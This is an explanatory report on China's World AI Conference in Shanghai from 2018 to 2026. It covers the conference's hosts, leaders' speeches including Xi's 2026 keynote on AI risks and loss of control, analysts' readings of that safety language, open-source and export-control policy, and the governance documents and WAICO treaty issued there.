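# The World AI Conference in Shanghai as a venue for China's official AI messaging

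## What is the World AI Conference, and who runs it?

The World AI Conference (WAIC; in full, World Artificial Intelligence Conference) is a yearly event in Shanghai that combines a trade fair for AI companies, a programme of talks and, since 2024, a diplomatic meeting on how countries should govern AI. The first took place in September 2018 and the ninth from 17 to 20 July 2026. Chinese central ministries, national science bodies and the Shanghai city government host it together, so the opening ceremony is also a state occasion. In 2026 Xi Jinping, China's president, gave the keynote in person for the first time.

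### A national plan and a city's answer to it

WAIC came out of industrial policy. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, released the New Generation AI Development Plan, the country's first strategy devoted to AI. DigiChina, a Stanford project that translates Chinese technology policy, published the English text in *China's 'New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan'* (2017). By 2020 Chinese AI was to keep pace with the world's most advanced, with a core industry worth more than 150 billion yuan. By 2025 parts of it were to lead the world, and the core industry was to pass 400 billion yuan. By 2030 China was to be the "world's primary AI innovation center", with a core industry above 1 trillion yuan. The plan is mostly about growth and national security, but one of its basic principles is that China should take an active part in the global "management" of AI.

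Three months later, the Shanghai Municipal Government issued *关于本市推动新一代人工智能发展的实施意见* (2017), its opinions on putting the national plan into effect. The city aimed for a local AI industry of more than 100 billion yuan by 2020. The document mentions conferences only once, in half a line. In the section on energising companies, the city promised to lower start-up costs, provide more public computing services, build an exchange platform for AI firms, form an industry alliance and "host high-end global AI conferences".

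Shanghai had already tried the format at the 2017 Global (Shanghai) Artificial Intelligence Innovation Summit. Mayor Ying Yong listened to advice from Chinese and foreign experts there and promised more money for basic research, according to Shine's *Mayor voices support for fledgling AI industry* (2017). Xuhui, the district that hosted the first WAIC, later traced the conference back to that summit. In a document on the Shanghai Municipal Government's website, district officials described such gatherings as an "amplifier" for the investment climate, which fairly summarizes what the city wanted from them.

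Deputy mayor Wu Qing announced the first conference on 4 July 2018, under the English name "AI World 2018" and with the State Council's approval. TechNode's *Shanghai announces AI World 2018* (2018) lists a programme of forums, product displays and contests in driverless cars, medicine, robots and human-computer interaction. At the closing ceremony of the 2019 conference on 31 August, the city unveiled a three-year AI action plan with subsidies of 30 percent for key projects, up to 20 million yuan each, according to Xinhua's *Shanghai unveils plan to promote AI industry* (2019). The plan listed the conference as a "hub-type innovation platform" for drawing in resources from around the world, as Thome (2026) points out in *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference*.

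### The hosts, and the arrival of the Foreign Ministry

USITO's *China's top leadership endorses artificial intelligence* (2018) lists seven hosts for the 2018 conference: three economic and technology ministries, the internet regulator, two national academies and the city of Shanghai. None of them handles foreign affairs. *Shanghai enters "AI moment" with upcoming 2026 World AI Conference* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, lists the Ministry of Foreign Affairs first among the 2026 hosts.

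China's Foreign Ministry became a host of the conference in 2024. WAIC's *关于 2023 世界人工智能大会情况介绍* (2023), an information sheet the organisers wrote for universities, lists eight hosts, and the ministry is not among them. The ministry is listed first of nine hosts in the account by UNIDO (2024), the UN's industrial development agency, whose director general spoke at the 2024 opening.

| Host | 2018 | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
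| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | no | no | yes | yes |
| National Development and Reform Commission (economic planning) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | yes | yes | yes | not named |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | yes | yes | yes | not named |
| Ministry of Education | no | no | yes | not named |
| Cyberspace Administration (internet regulator) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
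| Chinese Academy of Sciences | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Chinese Academy of Engineering | yes | yes | no | no |
| China Association for Science and Technology | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Shanghai city government | yes | yes | yes | yes |

("Not named" is there because Xinhua counted six ministries and commissions for 2026 and gave the names of only two.)

In 2024 the organisers added the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance and put it in the event's official title. The press conferences before the 2023 and 2024 events reflected this change. In June 2023 the speakers were two officials from the city's economic commission, one each from Pudong and Xuhui districts, and the chairman of an exhibition company (Shanghai Municipal Government, 2023). In June 2024 Sun Xiaobo of the Foreign Ministry attended to explain the new meeting. It would include a forum where government officials and heads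 of international organisations set out their policies (Shanghai Municipal Government, *Shanghai to host global conference on AI governance*, 2024). A representative of the Ministry of Science and Technology was to chair that forum.

WAIC's diplomatic purpose came from the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles for governing AI internationally that Xi had announced in October 2023. In it, China argued that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, and backed talks at the United Nations on an international body to govern AI. Such an initiative needs a venue where foreign governments can respond, and WAIC already brought foreign visitors to Shanghai every summer. *2024 World AI Conference* (He, 2024), a commentary for the Communist Party's newspaper, the People's Daily, called that year's event an important step in carrying out the initiative. Sun similarly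 said in July 2026 that China had built a platform for international exchange "on the basis of" the conference (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Coordinator for AI Affairs of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs Attends Press*, 2026).

Governance was already part of WAIC in 2023, when the organisers' sheet for universities listed four roles for the conference: technology weathervane, showcase, industry accelerator and governance council. The 2024 conference added foreign governments and China's foreign ministry.

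### Who each part is for

Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, went to the 2026 conference. She wrote in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that the leaders spoke in one building while the crowds were in the exhibition hall across the street, with a shopping mall in between.

The speeches have at least two audiences. Foreign delegations sit in the hall, and Chinese companies also listen because, as Sacks put it, officials signal policy from that stage and firms may benefit from following it. Representatives of about 80 countries and international organisations attended the High-Level Meeting in 2026, and dozens of bilateral and multilateral exchanges and business talks took place around it, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). Outsiders see little of this diplomacy beyond official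 summaries and photographs, such as Xinhua's (2026) coverage of the banquet that Xi and his wife, Peng Liyuan, gave for foreign dignitaries on the eve of the opening.

Specialists go to the forums, which numbered nearly 160 in 2026. At the smaller ones, Sacks heard people discuss whether AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) should have legal status, and whether humanoid robots should carry identity numbers from manufacture to disposal. International bodies run some of the forums, as UNESCO, UNIDO and the World Meteorological Organization did in 2025, according to *WORLD-CLASS PLATFORM FOR AI COOPERATION AND EXCHANGE*, a promotional feature in China Daily (Yuan, 2025).

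The exhibition is for everyone else. Sacks found a packed, overheated hall where many visitors headed for the humanoid robots and some companies gave cold water to anyone who followed them on WeChat. Investors and buyers have a separate track, in which a matchmaking service pairs procurement groups with suppliers, and companies sign project agreements at the closing ceremony with city officials present.

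### How a message travels: June and July 2026

The run-up to Xi's speech took a month, and the hosts divided the work.

On the morning of 17 June, the State Council Information Office, the central government's press office, held a briefing in Beijing on a white paper about global governance. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said there that China was speeding up preparations for the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), the intergovernmental body that 29 countries agreed to found a month later. *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body* (Zhao, 2026) reported his remarks in China Daily. At the same briefing, Zhou Haibing, deputy head of the national planning commission, announced that the World AI Conference would take place in Shanghai in July, and spoke of multilateralism and openness.

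That afternoon, thirty days before the opening, the organisers held their own press conference at a riverside hotel in Shanghai, where they discussed a theme, an app and new products. Yicai's *Over 300 AI Products to Make Their Global Debut at WAIC* (2026) reports that the head of the city's economic commission said more than 300 products would make their world debut. The Information Office then sent its version of the morning's briefing abroad through PR Newswire, a press-release service. The Indonesian news site Tirto published it as China SCIO's *China outlines next steps for advancing Global Governance Initiative* (2026).

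The Foreign Ministry and the city government appeared together at an event in Shanghai on 7 July, but each published only its own part, and the two accounts give rather different impressions of WAIC. The Foreign Ministry posted Sun's remarks about helping the Global South (the developing countries, among which China counts itself) build AI capacity through training, computing power and infrastructure. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai set to host record world AI event* (2026) covered floor space and the city's 394 major AI companies, whose combined business passed 637 billion yuan in 2025.

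A Foreign Ministry spokesperson announced on 13 July, four days before the opening, that Xi would speak, according to Xinhua's *Xi to attend opening ceremony of 2026 World AI Conference* (2026).

Xi spoke on the morning of Friday 17 July. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs posted its English account, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), at 16:09. The consulate in Chicago posted the same account with a time stamp of 16:45. Xinhua issued the full speech in English that day, and a China Daily website reprinted it as *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026). The State Council's English site also carried Xinhua's coverage.

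Through these channels, foreign officials and journalists get Beijing's own English wording within hours, without a reporter choosing the quotations. Analysts benefit too. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies noted in the DigiChina forum that Xi's fullest remarks on AI used to come from study sessions of the Politburo, the party's leadership body, and that outsiders saw only summaries. The number of websites that repost the text doesn't show how many people abroad read it.

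### A bigger fair

The exhibition has not shrunk as the conference has taken on a diplomatic role. The figures below come from the organisers or from reports that repeat their numbers.

| | 2018 | 2024 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Companies taking part | over 200 | over 500 | over 1,100 |
| Exhibition area (square metres) | – | 52,000 | over 100,000 |
| Projects signed | – | 24, worth over 40 billion yuan | 32, worth over 40.9 billion yuan |
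| Intended purchases | – | 15 billion yuan | 20.36 billion yuan |

The 2024 column is from Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2024 wraps up in Shanghai with fruitful outcomes* (2024), which also lists more than 300,000 visitors that year, nearly double the number in 2023. Organisers expected over 400 exhibitors in 2023 and counted over 800 in 2025, so the steepest growth came after the Foreign Ministry arrived. This was probably more a coincidence than an effect of diplomacy, since the industry itself was growing so fast. Shanghai's officials credited the city's AI sector for the larger fair in 2026.

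The financial figures call for more caution than the attendance figures. The 20.36 billion yuan in intended purchases is an estimate of what buyers at the fair might later order. The project total is planned investment under agreements signed at the closing ceremony, and it hardly changed between 2024 and 2026 while the number of companies doubled.

### The launch of Kimi K3

The most talked-about product of the 2026 conference, Kimi K3, came from outside the official programme. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, announced the model, which has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numerical values a model learns in training). Moonshot called it the world's largest open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters anyone may download, run and modify, and planned to release the weights before 27 July. Moonshot said K3 performs close to the level of Anthropic's Fable, one of the strongest American models,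 according to AsiaOne's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* (2026).

Accounts of when Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 differ by a day. ChinaTechNews' *What Does the Latest Development from China's Moonshot AI Mean for Competitors?* (2026) and Thome both date the announcement to Thursday 16 July, the day before the conference. In *Moonshot AI releases 'world's largest open-source model' Kimi K3*, a report for the party-run Global Times, Zhang (2026) cited a company post from the Friday and linked the launch to the opening of WAIC. On either date, the model appeared within about a day of Xi's speech.

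DigiChina's editors called the release "seemingly coordinated", and the public evidence supports nothing stronger. No official or company statement in the coverage describes an agreement on timing. Commercial reasons could also explain why Moonshot launched that week. Trade watchers had long expected a large model from the company in the third quarter, which began on 1 July, and the conference was a popular place to launch one, with more than 260 large models debuting there by the organisers' count. Moonshot's stand in the exhibition hall does not look like something the state staged either. Sacks found it rather bare, with staff offering free usage credits to visitors who followed the company on social media.

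## What have China's leaders said there, and how has it changed?

### 2018: a letter from Xi and a speech about a "global village"

Xi sent a letter to the first conference, and Li Qiang, then the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai, read it out at the opening. The Shanghai Commission of Economy and Informatization's *President Xi Jingping sent a congratulatory letter* (2018) summarizes it. Xi wrote that AI was bringing new energy to the economy but also raised problems of law, security, employment, ethics and government that countries should work on together. He said China was willing to develop AI with others, keep it secure and share the results. The most specific part of the letter was a list of areas for cooperation: technology, data sharing and markets for applications.

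Liu He, a vice-premier and China's top negotiator in the trade war with the United States, also spoke. He said that countries, as "members of a global village", should show each other understanding and respect and work together to manage a technology that can both help and harm. He invited foreign companies into China's "immense market", according to the South China Morning Post's *China urges AI elites to unite in 'global village'*. *Nation aims to boost AI to benefit world* (He, 2018) reported that Liu also promised stronger protection of intellectual property. Weak protection was one of Washington's main complaints in the trade dispute. In the published accounts, neither Xi's letter nor Liu's speech criticized another country.

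### 2019 to 2023: mostly about Shanghai

For the next five years, the opening speeches were largely about the host city. Li Qiang, still party secretary, gave the main speech in 2019, 2020 and 2021. Mayor Gong Zheng gave it in 2022, and Chen Jining, the new party secretary, gave it in 2023. Each year, the central government's speaker came from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology.

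In 2019 Li praised "openness", "innovation" and "inclusiveness" as ways to achieve Shanghai's own AI ambitions (He and He, *Shanghai striving to be nexus of artificial intelligence development*, 2019). The vice-minister, Wang Zhijun, repeated the three areas of cooperation from Xi's letter and invited multinationals to open AI research centres in China. In 2020 Li tied AI to the "dual cycle", a new national policy of relying more on the domestic market while keeping up foreign trade (Shanghai Commission of Economy and Informatization, *The Cloud Summit of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference 2020*, 2020). In 2021 he wanted AI to drive the city's digital transformation and make it a "Shanghai Highland" of the industry (Shanghai Commission of Economy and Informatization, *Global experts in the field of artificial intelligence gathered in Shanghai today*, 2021). That speech was about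 city policy, but a small part of it still dealt with risk. According to a longer Chinese summary by the Shanghai news site Kankanews (2021), he called for a rational response to risks and a better balance between development and security.

The 2022 conference focused heavily on the metaverse, or shared virtual worlds. Gong reported that Shanghai's AI output had passed 300 billion yuan a year and that a third of China's AI talent worked there, according to Shine's *AI ready to reshape all industries as WAIC speakers share visions*. The 2023 conference opened seven months after ChatGPT's release, but Chen and the vice-minister Xu Xiaolan still talked about industry. Chen spoke of Shanghai as an "AI highland", and Xu spoke of new industrial policies and a complete supply chain. It was Elon Musk, speaking by video, who warned that a superintelligent system might outsmart people (China Daily's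 *Event showcases nation's leading role, breakthroughs in artificial intelligence* (2023)).

### Li Qiang comes back as premier

Li, by then premier, the head of China's government, opened the conference in July 2024. He began by recalling the 2018 letter, and took his list of challenges (law, security, employment and ethics) almost directly from it, but he asked more of other governments. *Li Qiang Attends and Addresses the Opening Ceremony* (2024), a summary published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that he called for joint research, data flows across borders, free trade in equipment and stable supply chains. He also called for an "open, fair and non-discriminatory" environment for AI, help for developing countries, and an international mechanism, open to all, that would keep AI "safe, reliable, and controllable". The United States was already restricting sales of advanced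 chips to China, so the passages on trade and discrimination were probably aimed at those controls.

Accounts of Li's 2025 speech differ. In the official summary, translated by Geopolitechs (2025), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, Li described AI as a public good that humanity must control. He promised more open-source work, offered Chinese experience and products to the Global South, and proposed the organisation that became WAICO. Journalists reported a sharper speech, with complaints that do not appear in the official summary. *China calls for global 'consensus' on AI regulation* (Sobhan, 2025), which draws on the news agencies AFP and Reuters, says Li warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. He complained of monopolistic control, a shortage of chips and limits on the exchange of talent, without naming the United States, which had published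 its own AI Action Plan days earlier.

The 2018 letter and both of Li's speeches as premier are public only as official summaries and some quotations reported by journalists. Xinhua's *习近平致信祝贺2018世界人工智能大会开幕* (2018), for example, paraphrases the letter with "Xi pointed out". For Xi's 2026 keynote, however, a provincial foreign affairs office posted the full text in Chinese and English side by side. An expression that first appears in 2026 could therefore have been in an earlier speech but left out of the summary, so only ranks and broad themes can be compared across the years.

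| Message | Speaker's rank | Main promise | Risks named | Criticism of unnamed rivals | Offer to other countries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Xi's letter, 2018 | President | Joint development, shared results | Law, security, employment, ethics, governance | None reported | Cooperation on technology, data and markets |
| Liu He, 2018 | Vice-premier | AI in an "open environment" | A double-edged technology | None reported | Access to China's market |
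| Li Qiang, 2024 | Premier | Inclusive development, common rules | Law, security, employment, ethics | Implied in "non-discriminatory" | Support for capacity building |
| Li Qiang, 2025 | Premier | AI as a public good | Security risks, in general terms | "Exclusive game", monopolistic control | Open source, shared experience, a new organisation |
| Xi, 2026 | President | Open development, AI under human control | "Inherent and secondary" risks, misuse, loss of control | "Overstretching" national security | Training, cooperation centres, weather warnings |

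From the start, China's leaders have spoken of shared benefit and joint work on risks, and the letter's offer to promote development, keep security and share results would fit in the 2026 keynote. The word "controllable" is also old, as Chinese governance principles posted by the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2019) already called for the "safety, reliability and controllability" of AI. Li introduced the attention to developing countries and the complaints about other countries' restrictions in his speeches as premier. In 2026 Xi added a fuller account of the dangers of AI itself.

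### Xi's four observations

Xi (2026) began *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* with the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where researchers introduced the term artificial intelligence. He asked how people should "get along with thinking machines" and how to ensure security when algorithms take part in decisions. The speech centered on four "observations", which read more like recommendations to governments.

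The first was about openness and growth. Xi argued that AI is moving "from the digital world into the physical world", so countries should encourage open source and sharing while they modernise old industries and build new ones.

The second was about security, and its wording has drawn the most comment. Xi said AI should be a "trusted tool" and countries should take its "inherent and secondary risks" seriously. The Chinese terms are 内生 (arising from within) and 衍生 (derived). The natural reading is that some risks come from the system itself and others from its use, but Xi gave no examples. He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent misuse and keep AI "always under human control".

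But Xi also said countries should oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and putting one country's security above that of others. He was obviously referring to American export controls, though he named neither the controls nor the country. His two demands are compatible, since a government can police dangerous systems at home without blocking trade in ordinary ones. But Xi did not say how to tell a legitimate security measure from an overstretched one, and China soon had security measures of its own to defend.

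In his third observation, Xi warned that AI should not erode the diversity of civilisations or the distinctiveness of national cultures. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, thinks this may appeal to countries without leading AI companies, but doubts that Beijing would put diversity ahead of its political preferences. She points to Taiwan, which is building a language model on its own government data, minority languages and traditional characters to depend less on Chinese models, and writes that it is hard to imagine Beijing supporting that effort.

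The fourth covered global governance. Xi backed the United Nations, help for the Global South and closer coordination of development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. In 2024, Li had asked for coordination on the same three things, but Xi now wanted a framework "at an early date".

Near the end, after the section on China's aid and the founding of WAICO, Xi called for precise oversight and for constantly refined measures to "forestall loss of control". None of his four observations mentions loss of control, so the debate over his safety language concerns this short phrase and the second observation.

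### How much does the safety language mean?

Nine days before the keynote, Xi told a gathering of Chinese scientists that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword". Liu He had used much the same image in 2018, but the words "increasingly apparent" were new. In *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026), the consultancy Trivium China thought Xi's tone had moved from AI that "might go wrong" to AI that "is going wrong".

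Rebecca Arcesati, commenting in the same DigiChina forum as Costigan, said the keynote was the first time Xi was known to have mentioned loss of control over AI specifically. In January he had raised the danger of losing control of future technologies in general, at a closed study session of the party leadership. She does not think the phrase proves that China's leaders worry about alignment, meaning whether an AI system's aims match what its makers intend. "Control" in Chinese policy has also meant political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology. An essay published the day before the speech in the party's main theory journal pointed to a broad idea of human control that includes preserving human judgment and power. Arcesati sees the word "inherent" as the best hint of concern about flaws in the models themselves.

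Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group put more weight on where Xi placed safety in his speech. She wrote in the DigiChina forum that Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of a speech or mention it in a catch-all sentence, whereas Xi gave the two kinds of risk a prominent place and asked for an early warning system. She called this a "subtle but meaningful posture shift". She thinks it happened because Chinese models have come close to the most capable ones, so dangers that once looked distant now concern Chinese products, and because a country that wants to lead has to address other countries' fears. Lu left open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic. She also noted that China still places only modest requirements on the underlying models and focuses on how people apply them.

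*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) presents two visitors' differing impressions of the conference. Paul Triolo, of the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, called Xi's reference to AI safety "groundbreaking". A leading safety researcher joked to him that the remarks "could have been written by me". Triolo's stronger evidence comes from the work of Chinese institutions. At the conference, Zhou Bowen, director of the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, presented a system for testing models and agents throughout their development, including their use of tools. A research group in Beijing works on catastrophic risks, and Tsinghua University works on international testing standards. Triolo sees a network of safety bodies taking shape in place of a single national institute.

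Alvin Wang Graylin, of the same centre, heard something different from company staff and people close to the regulators. The latter told him that "safety" in practice means information control, or making sure that AI output follows the state's content rules. They paid little attention to chemical, biological or nuclear misuse. The labs treated safety as a matter of compliance and already found the rules burdensome, and loss of control was largely absent from their priorities. Several of his contacts argued that American chip restrictions make this worse because a lab short of computing power will test less thoroughly, though this argument also suits companies that want more chips.

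These accounts conflict less than they first appear to, because they cover different subjects. Arcesati and Lu were interpreting a leader's words, Triolo was looking mainly at research institutions, and Graylin was describing regulators and companies. Graylin also noticed growing interest in loss of control at some safety institutions, while Triolo found little public evidence that the Shanghai laboratory can require Alibaba or DeepSeek to hand over a model before release. Safety researchers probably gained standing from the speech but not, so far, authority over developers. However, Graylin's evidence comes from unnamed contacts around one event, and a change in leaders' priorities would take longer than a week to reach the labs.

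Events since July support both sides. In September China and the United States set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). This was the kind of opening Lu had hoped for. In October the commerce ministry used Xi's language for another purpose, justifying new limits on technology exports partly as "ensuring that AI remains under human control" (Chan, *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*, 2026). The ministry did name one danger that safety researchers would recognise, systems that write and modify malicious software on their own. But export limits do little to show whether AI models are safe within China.

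### The promise of openness

Xi's support for open source came at an awkward time. On 7 July, ten days before the speech, Reuters reported that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. The commerce ministry was leading the talks, according to Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026). They covered both closed and open models, including unreleased ones (Nusca, *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models*, 2026). In May the government had begun requiring some leading AI staff at private companies to get approval before travelling abroad (Bloomberg Law, *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms*, 2026), less than a year after Li complained in Shanghai about limits on the exchange of talent.

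Kristy Loke, a researcher on Chinese AI governance who also wrote for Graylin and colleagues, still takes the promise seriously. She traces it to American sanctions from 2018 onward, which persuaded Beijing to make core technologies at home while keeping its links with foreign innovation. She sees openness as a long-term strategy for spreading Chinese technology and know-how, and considers whether future models have open weights "almost beside the point". She expects regulators to ban clear misuse, test models before release and leave most of the field open, as they have done with AI-generated content since 2023. The weakness of this reading is that it is hard to disprove, because if openness does not depend on open weights, Beijing could close its best models and still claim to be open.

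Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, writing for DigiChina, saw a more conditional commitment to open source in the speech. Bigger models cost more to train, which gives companies a reason to keep them closed and charge for them, and more capable models are riskier to release. She took the speech as a sign that China is not ready to give up open source "just yet", because free models offer a rare chance to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. She also expected more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish.

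The labs' leaders did not seem worried. They told Graylin that the government was not pressing them to close their models, and they described Alibaba's more closed approach as a business decision. Graylin concluded that either the labs had not heard of the plans, officials disagreed among themselves, or the limits would be narrower than the reports suggested.

Draft rules from October support the last of these explanations. On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Models with 2 trillion or more parameters or certain world-leading capabilities could face restrictions. The draft names no models, but Chan pointed out that Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max are both over the size limit. The ministries would ban exports of core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents built for uses such as national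 defence. According to AsiaOne, the controls would not cover technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers, or access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. It also reported that open-source exports would get simplified licences. Some transfers needed registration from the day of the announcement, and the public had until 15 November to comment on the draft.

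Six days after the announcement, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them for use abroad (ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026)). The registrations are hard to reconcile with a general retreat from open models, and they support Loke's and Schaefer's expectation that regulators would stop short of a blanket ban. But companies now register to release models openly, and the state could become less willing to approve them.

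The draft's exemptions matter for the countries Xi was addressing. Graylin found that Chinese labs earn little from text models at home and depend on foreign demand for growth. The draft leaves that business alone by exempting online access, but it controls the transfer of the models themselves. A ministry or start-up in a poorer country could keep paying to use a large Chinese model over the internet, but whether it could download the newest one, run it on local machines and adapt it could depend on a Chinese export licence. Semafor's *China mulls curbing foreign access to its AI models* had warned in July that such limits could undercut Beijing's presentation of open models as a development tool for lower-income countries.

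The draft also weakens Xi's complaint about "overstretching" national security, since China's commerce ministry cited national security as a reason for its own controls. Beijing can answer that its rules are narrow and that Washington went further in June by asking Anthropic to keep foreign nationals away from its strongest models, a restriction Washington later lifted. In his report on the conference, Graylin had already raised the sceptics' reply that China may be adopting the methods it condemns if it controls the export of its models.

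## What do the documents issued there commit anyone to?

The agreement founding WAICO is the only treaty among the main documents that came out of WAIC between 2024 and 2026. The others are statements and plans from the conference or from Chinese ministries, and no foreign government is reported to have agreed to any of them.

| Document | Issued by | Agreed to by | Binding? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
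| Shanghai Declaration, July 2024 | The conference | No one named | No |
| 2025 Action Plan | The conference | No one named | No |
| Initiative on AI agents, July 2026 | Cyberspace Administration and other organisations | No one else named | No |
| Action plan on AI ethics, July 2026 | Drafted under the guidance of the industry ministry and others | No one else named | No |
| Action plan on development cooperation, July 2026 | National Development and Reform Commission and other departments | No one else named | Not on other countries |
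| WAICO agreement, July 2026 | The signatory governments | 38 governments by November | Yes, once a government ratifies or accepts it |

### The Shanghai Declaration

The conference issued the *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office, 2024) on 4 July 2024. Its five parts cover developing AI, keeping it safe, building a system to govern it, involving the public, and improving people's lives. Phrases such as "we agree" and "we resolve" make it read like a joint communiqué between governments. But the text never defines "we" and lists no signatories, although some accounts of the conference mention signatories.

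In the last paragraph of the declaration, "we" look forward to positive responses from governments, scientists and industry. There would be little reason to ask governments for a response if they had adopted the declaration, so "we" most likely means the conference itself, and in practice its Chinese hosts.

Much of the content is hard to object to. The safety part covers privacy, protection against hacking, and AI that people can review, monitor and trace. It encourages countries to test systems according to their risk and to set up ethics reviews. It also includes joint action against disinformation and terrorists' use of AI. There are no deadlines, budgets or reporting duties, so nobody could show that a country had failed to comply.

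A few passages are more political. One opposes "technical barriers", which fits China's complaints about chip controls. Another calls on those who supply AI abroad to follow the receiving country's laws and respect its social system, religion and values. That would support Beijing's content rules for foreign companies in China. Governments buying Chinese systems can also read it as an assurance that they need not expect criticism of how they use them.

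### The 2025 Action Plan and its American counterpart

The conference also published the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) on 26 July 2025. The plan addresses "all parties", and most of its 13 points begin with what "we need to" do. As with the declaration, no government signed it, but the plan is more practical, and some of its proposals are specific enough to check.

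On safety, it proposes prompt risk assessments, a system for testing AI, different rules for different levels of risk, and shared information about threats and emergencies. It also proposes ways to trace AI services to prevent misuse. It doesn't specify which dangers to test for or what result should stop a release.

The plan backs cross-border open-source communities, safety guidelines for them, and the sharing of technical documentation. But it limits the open flow of technology to "non-sensitive" resources, which left room for the export controls that China drafted fifteen months later.

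On capacity building, it encourages leading AI countries to build infrastructure and laboratories with developing countries, train people there and help create datasets. It also suggests platforms through which countries could recognise each other's safety assessments. A small country that trusts whoever ran the tests could then avoid the expense of repeating them.

The plan treats the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI and supports an early start for two UN bodies, a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both now exist. The first Global Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, was the first meeting of all UN members devoted to governing AI, according to Graylin and colleagues. Little of this is due to the Shanghai plan, because UN members had already agreed to create both bodies in the Global Digital Compact of 2024.

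The White House released *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025, three days before China released its plan. *China unveils Global AI Governance Action Plan two days after US strategy*, published by CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, puts the gap at two days. China had been preparing WAIC for months, so the dates alone don't show that Beijing wrote its plan in response.

CADE contrasts an American plan that promotes American models and resists restrictions by individual states with a Chinese one that stresses multilateralism and development. This contrast understates what the plans share, since both favour open models and call for more testing. The larger difference is that the American plan assigns work to named federal agencies, including exporting American AI to allies and countering Chinese influence in international bodies, while the Chinese plan gives no ministry a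 task. The Chinese plan did, however, offer more to other countries.

### Three plans on 17 July 2026

On the day of Xi's keynote, Chinese ministries and regulators presented three more documents at WAIC.

The first is about AI agents. The Cyberspace Administration and other organisations want agents from different companies and countries to work together. CADE's *China proposes global cooperation initiative for AI agents* lists shared methods for identifying agents, common interfaces and communication rules, and infrastructure that does not tie users to a single company. The initiative also covers cybersecurity, cross-border data transfers and support for developing countries. CADE describes it as an invitation to help draft standards rather than a binding agreement. Technical standards can still have a large effect without a treaty, because companies that want their agents to work with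 everyone else's have to follow the most widely adopted standard.

The second, on ethics, comes from work guided by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. It covers ethical oversight from design to use, risk-based regulation, and research on explaining AI decisions and reducing bias. According to CADE's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance*, the ministry said it would work with international organisations to carry out the plan. One of the clearest measures, adding AI ethics to China's national education system, is domestic.

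The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning ministry, issued the development cooperation plan together with other departments. The plan covers eight areas, including data, computing power, open source and training, according to China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). The commission also published ten case studies of Chinese AI projects with other countries, the third such collection in three years. The case studies show that cooperation exists, but they can't show how well projects usually go, because the ministry in charge chose them.

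### How WAICO became a treaty

Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization at WAIC on 26 July 2025 to support "open, inclusive and equitable" development and governance, in the words of China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). Ma Zhaoxu of the Foreign Ministry said it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join. Its charter had not yet been published at that point, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*.

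Xi took the idea to the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea that November, and Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) includes the summit in its account of the preparations. Caixin Global, a Chinese business publication, reports that the work sped up after China and Zambia promoted AI capacity building at UN headquarters in New York. Zambia became one of the founders.

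Chinese Foreign Minister Wang Yi and representatives of 28 other governments signed the agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), it creates an independent intergovernmental organisation that has its seat in Shanghai and follows the purposes of the UN Charter. The organisation's stated aim is to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

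*After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, published by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese technical standards, describes how WAICO will work. A Council makes the decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can set up working groups and other subsidiary bodies. Any state may join, and the Council can admit non-member states and intergovernmental organisations as observers.

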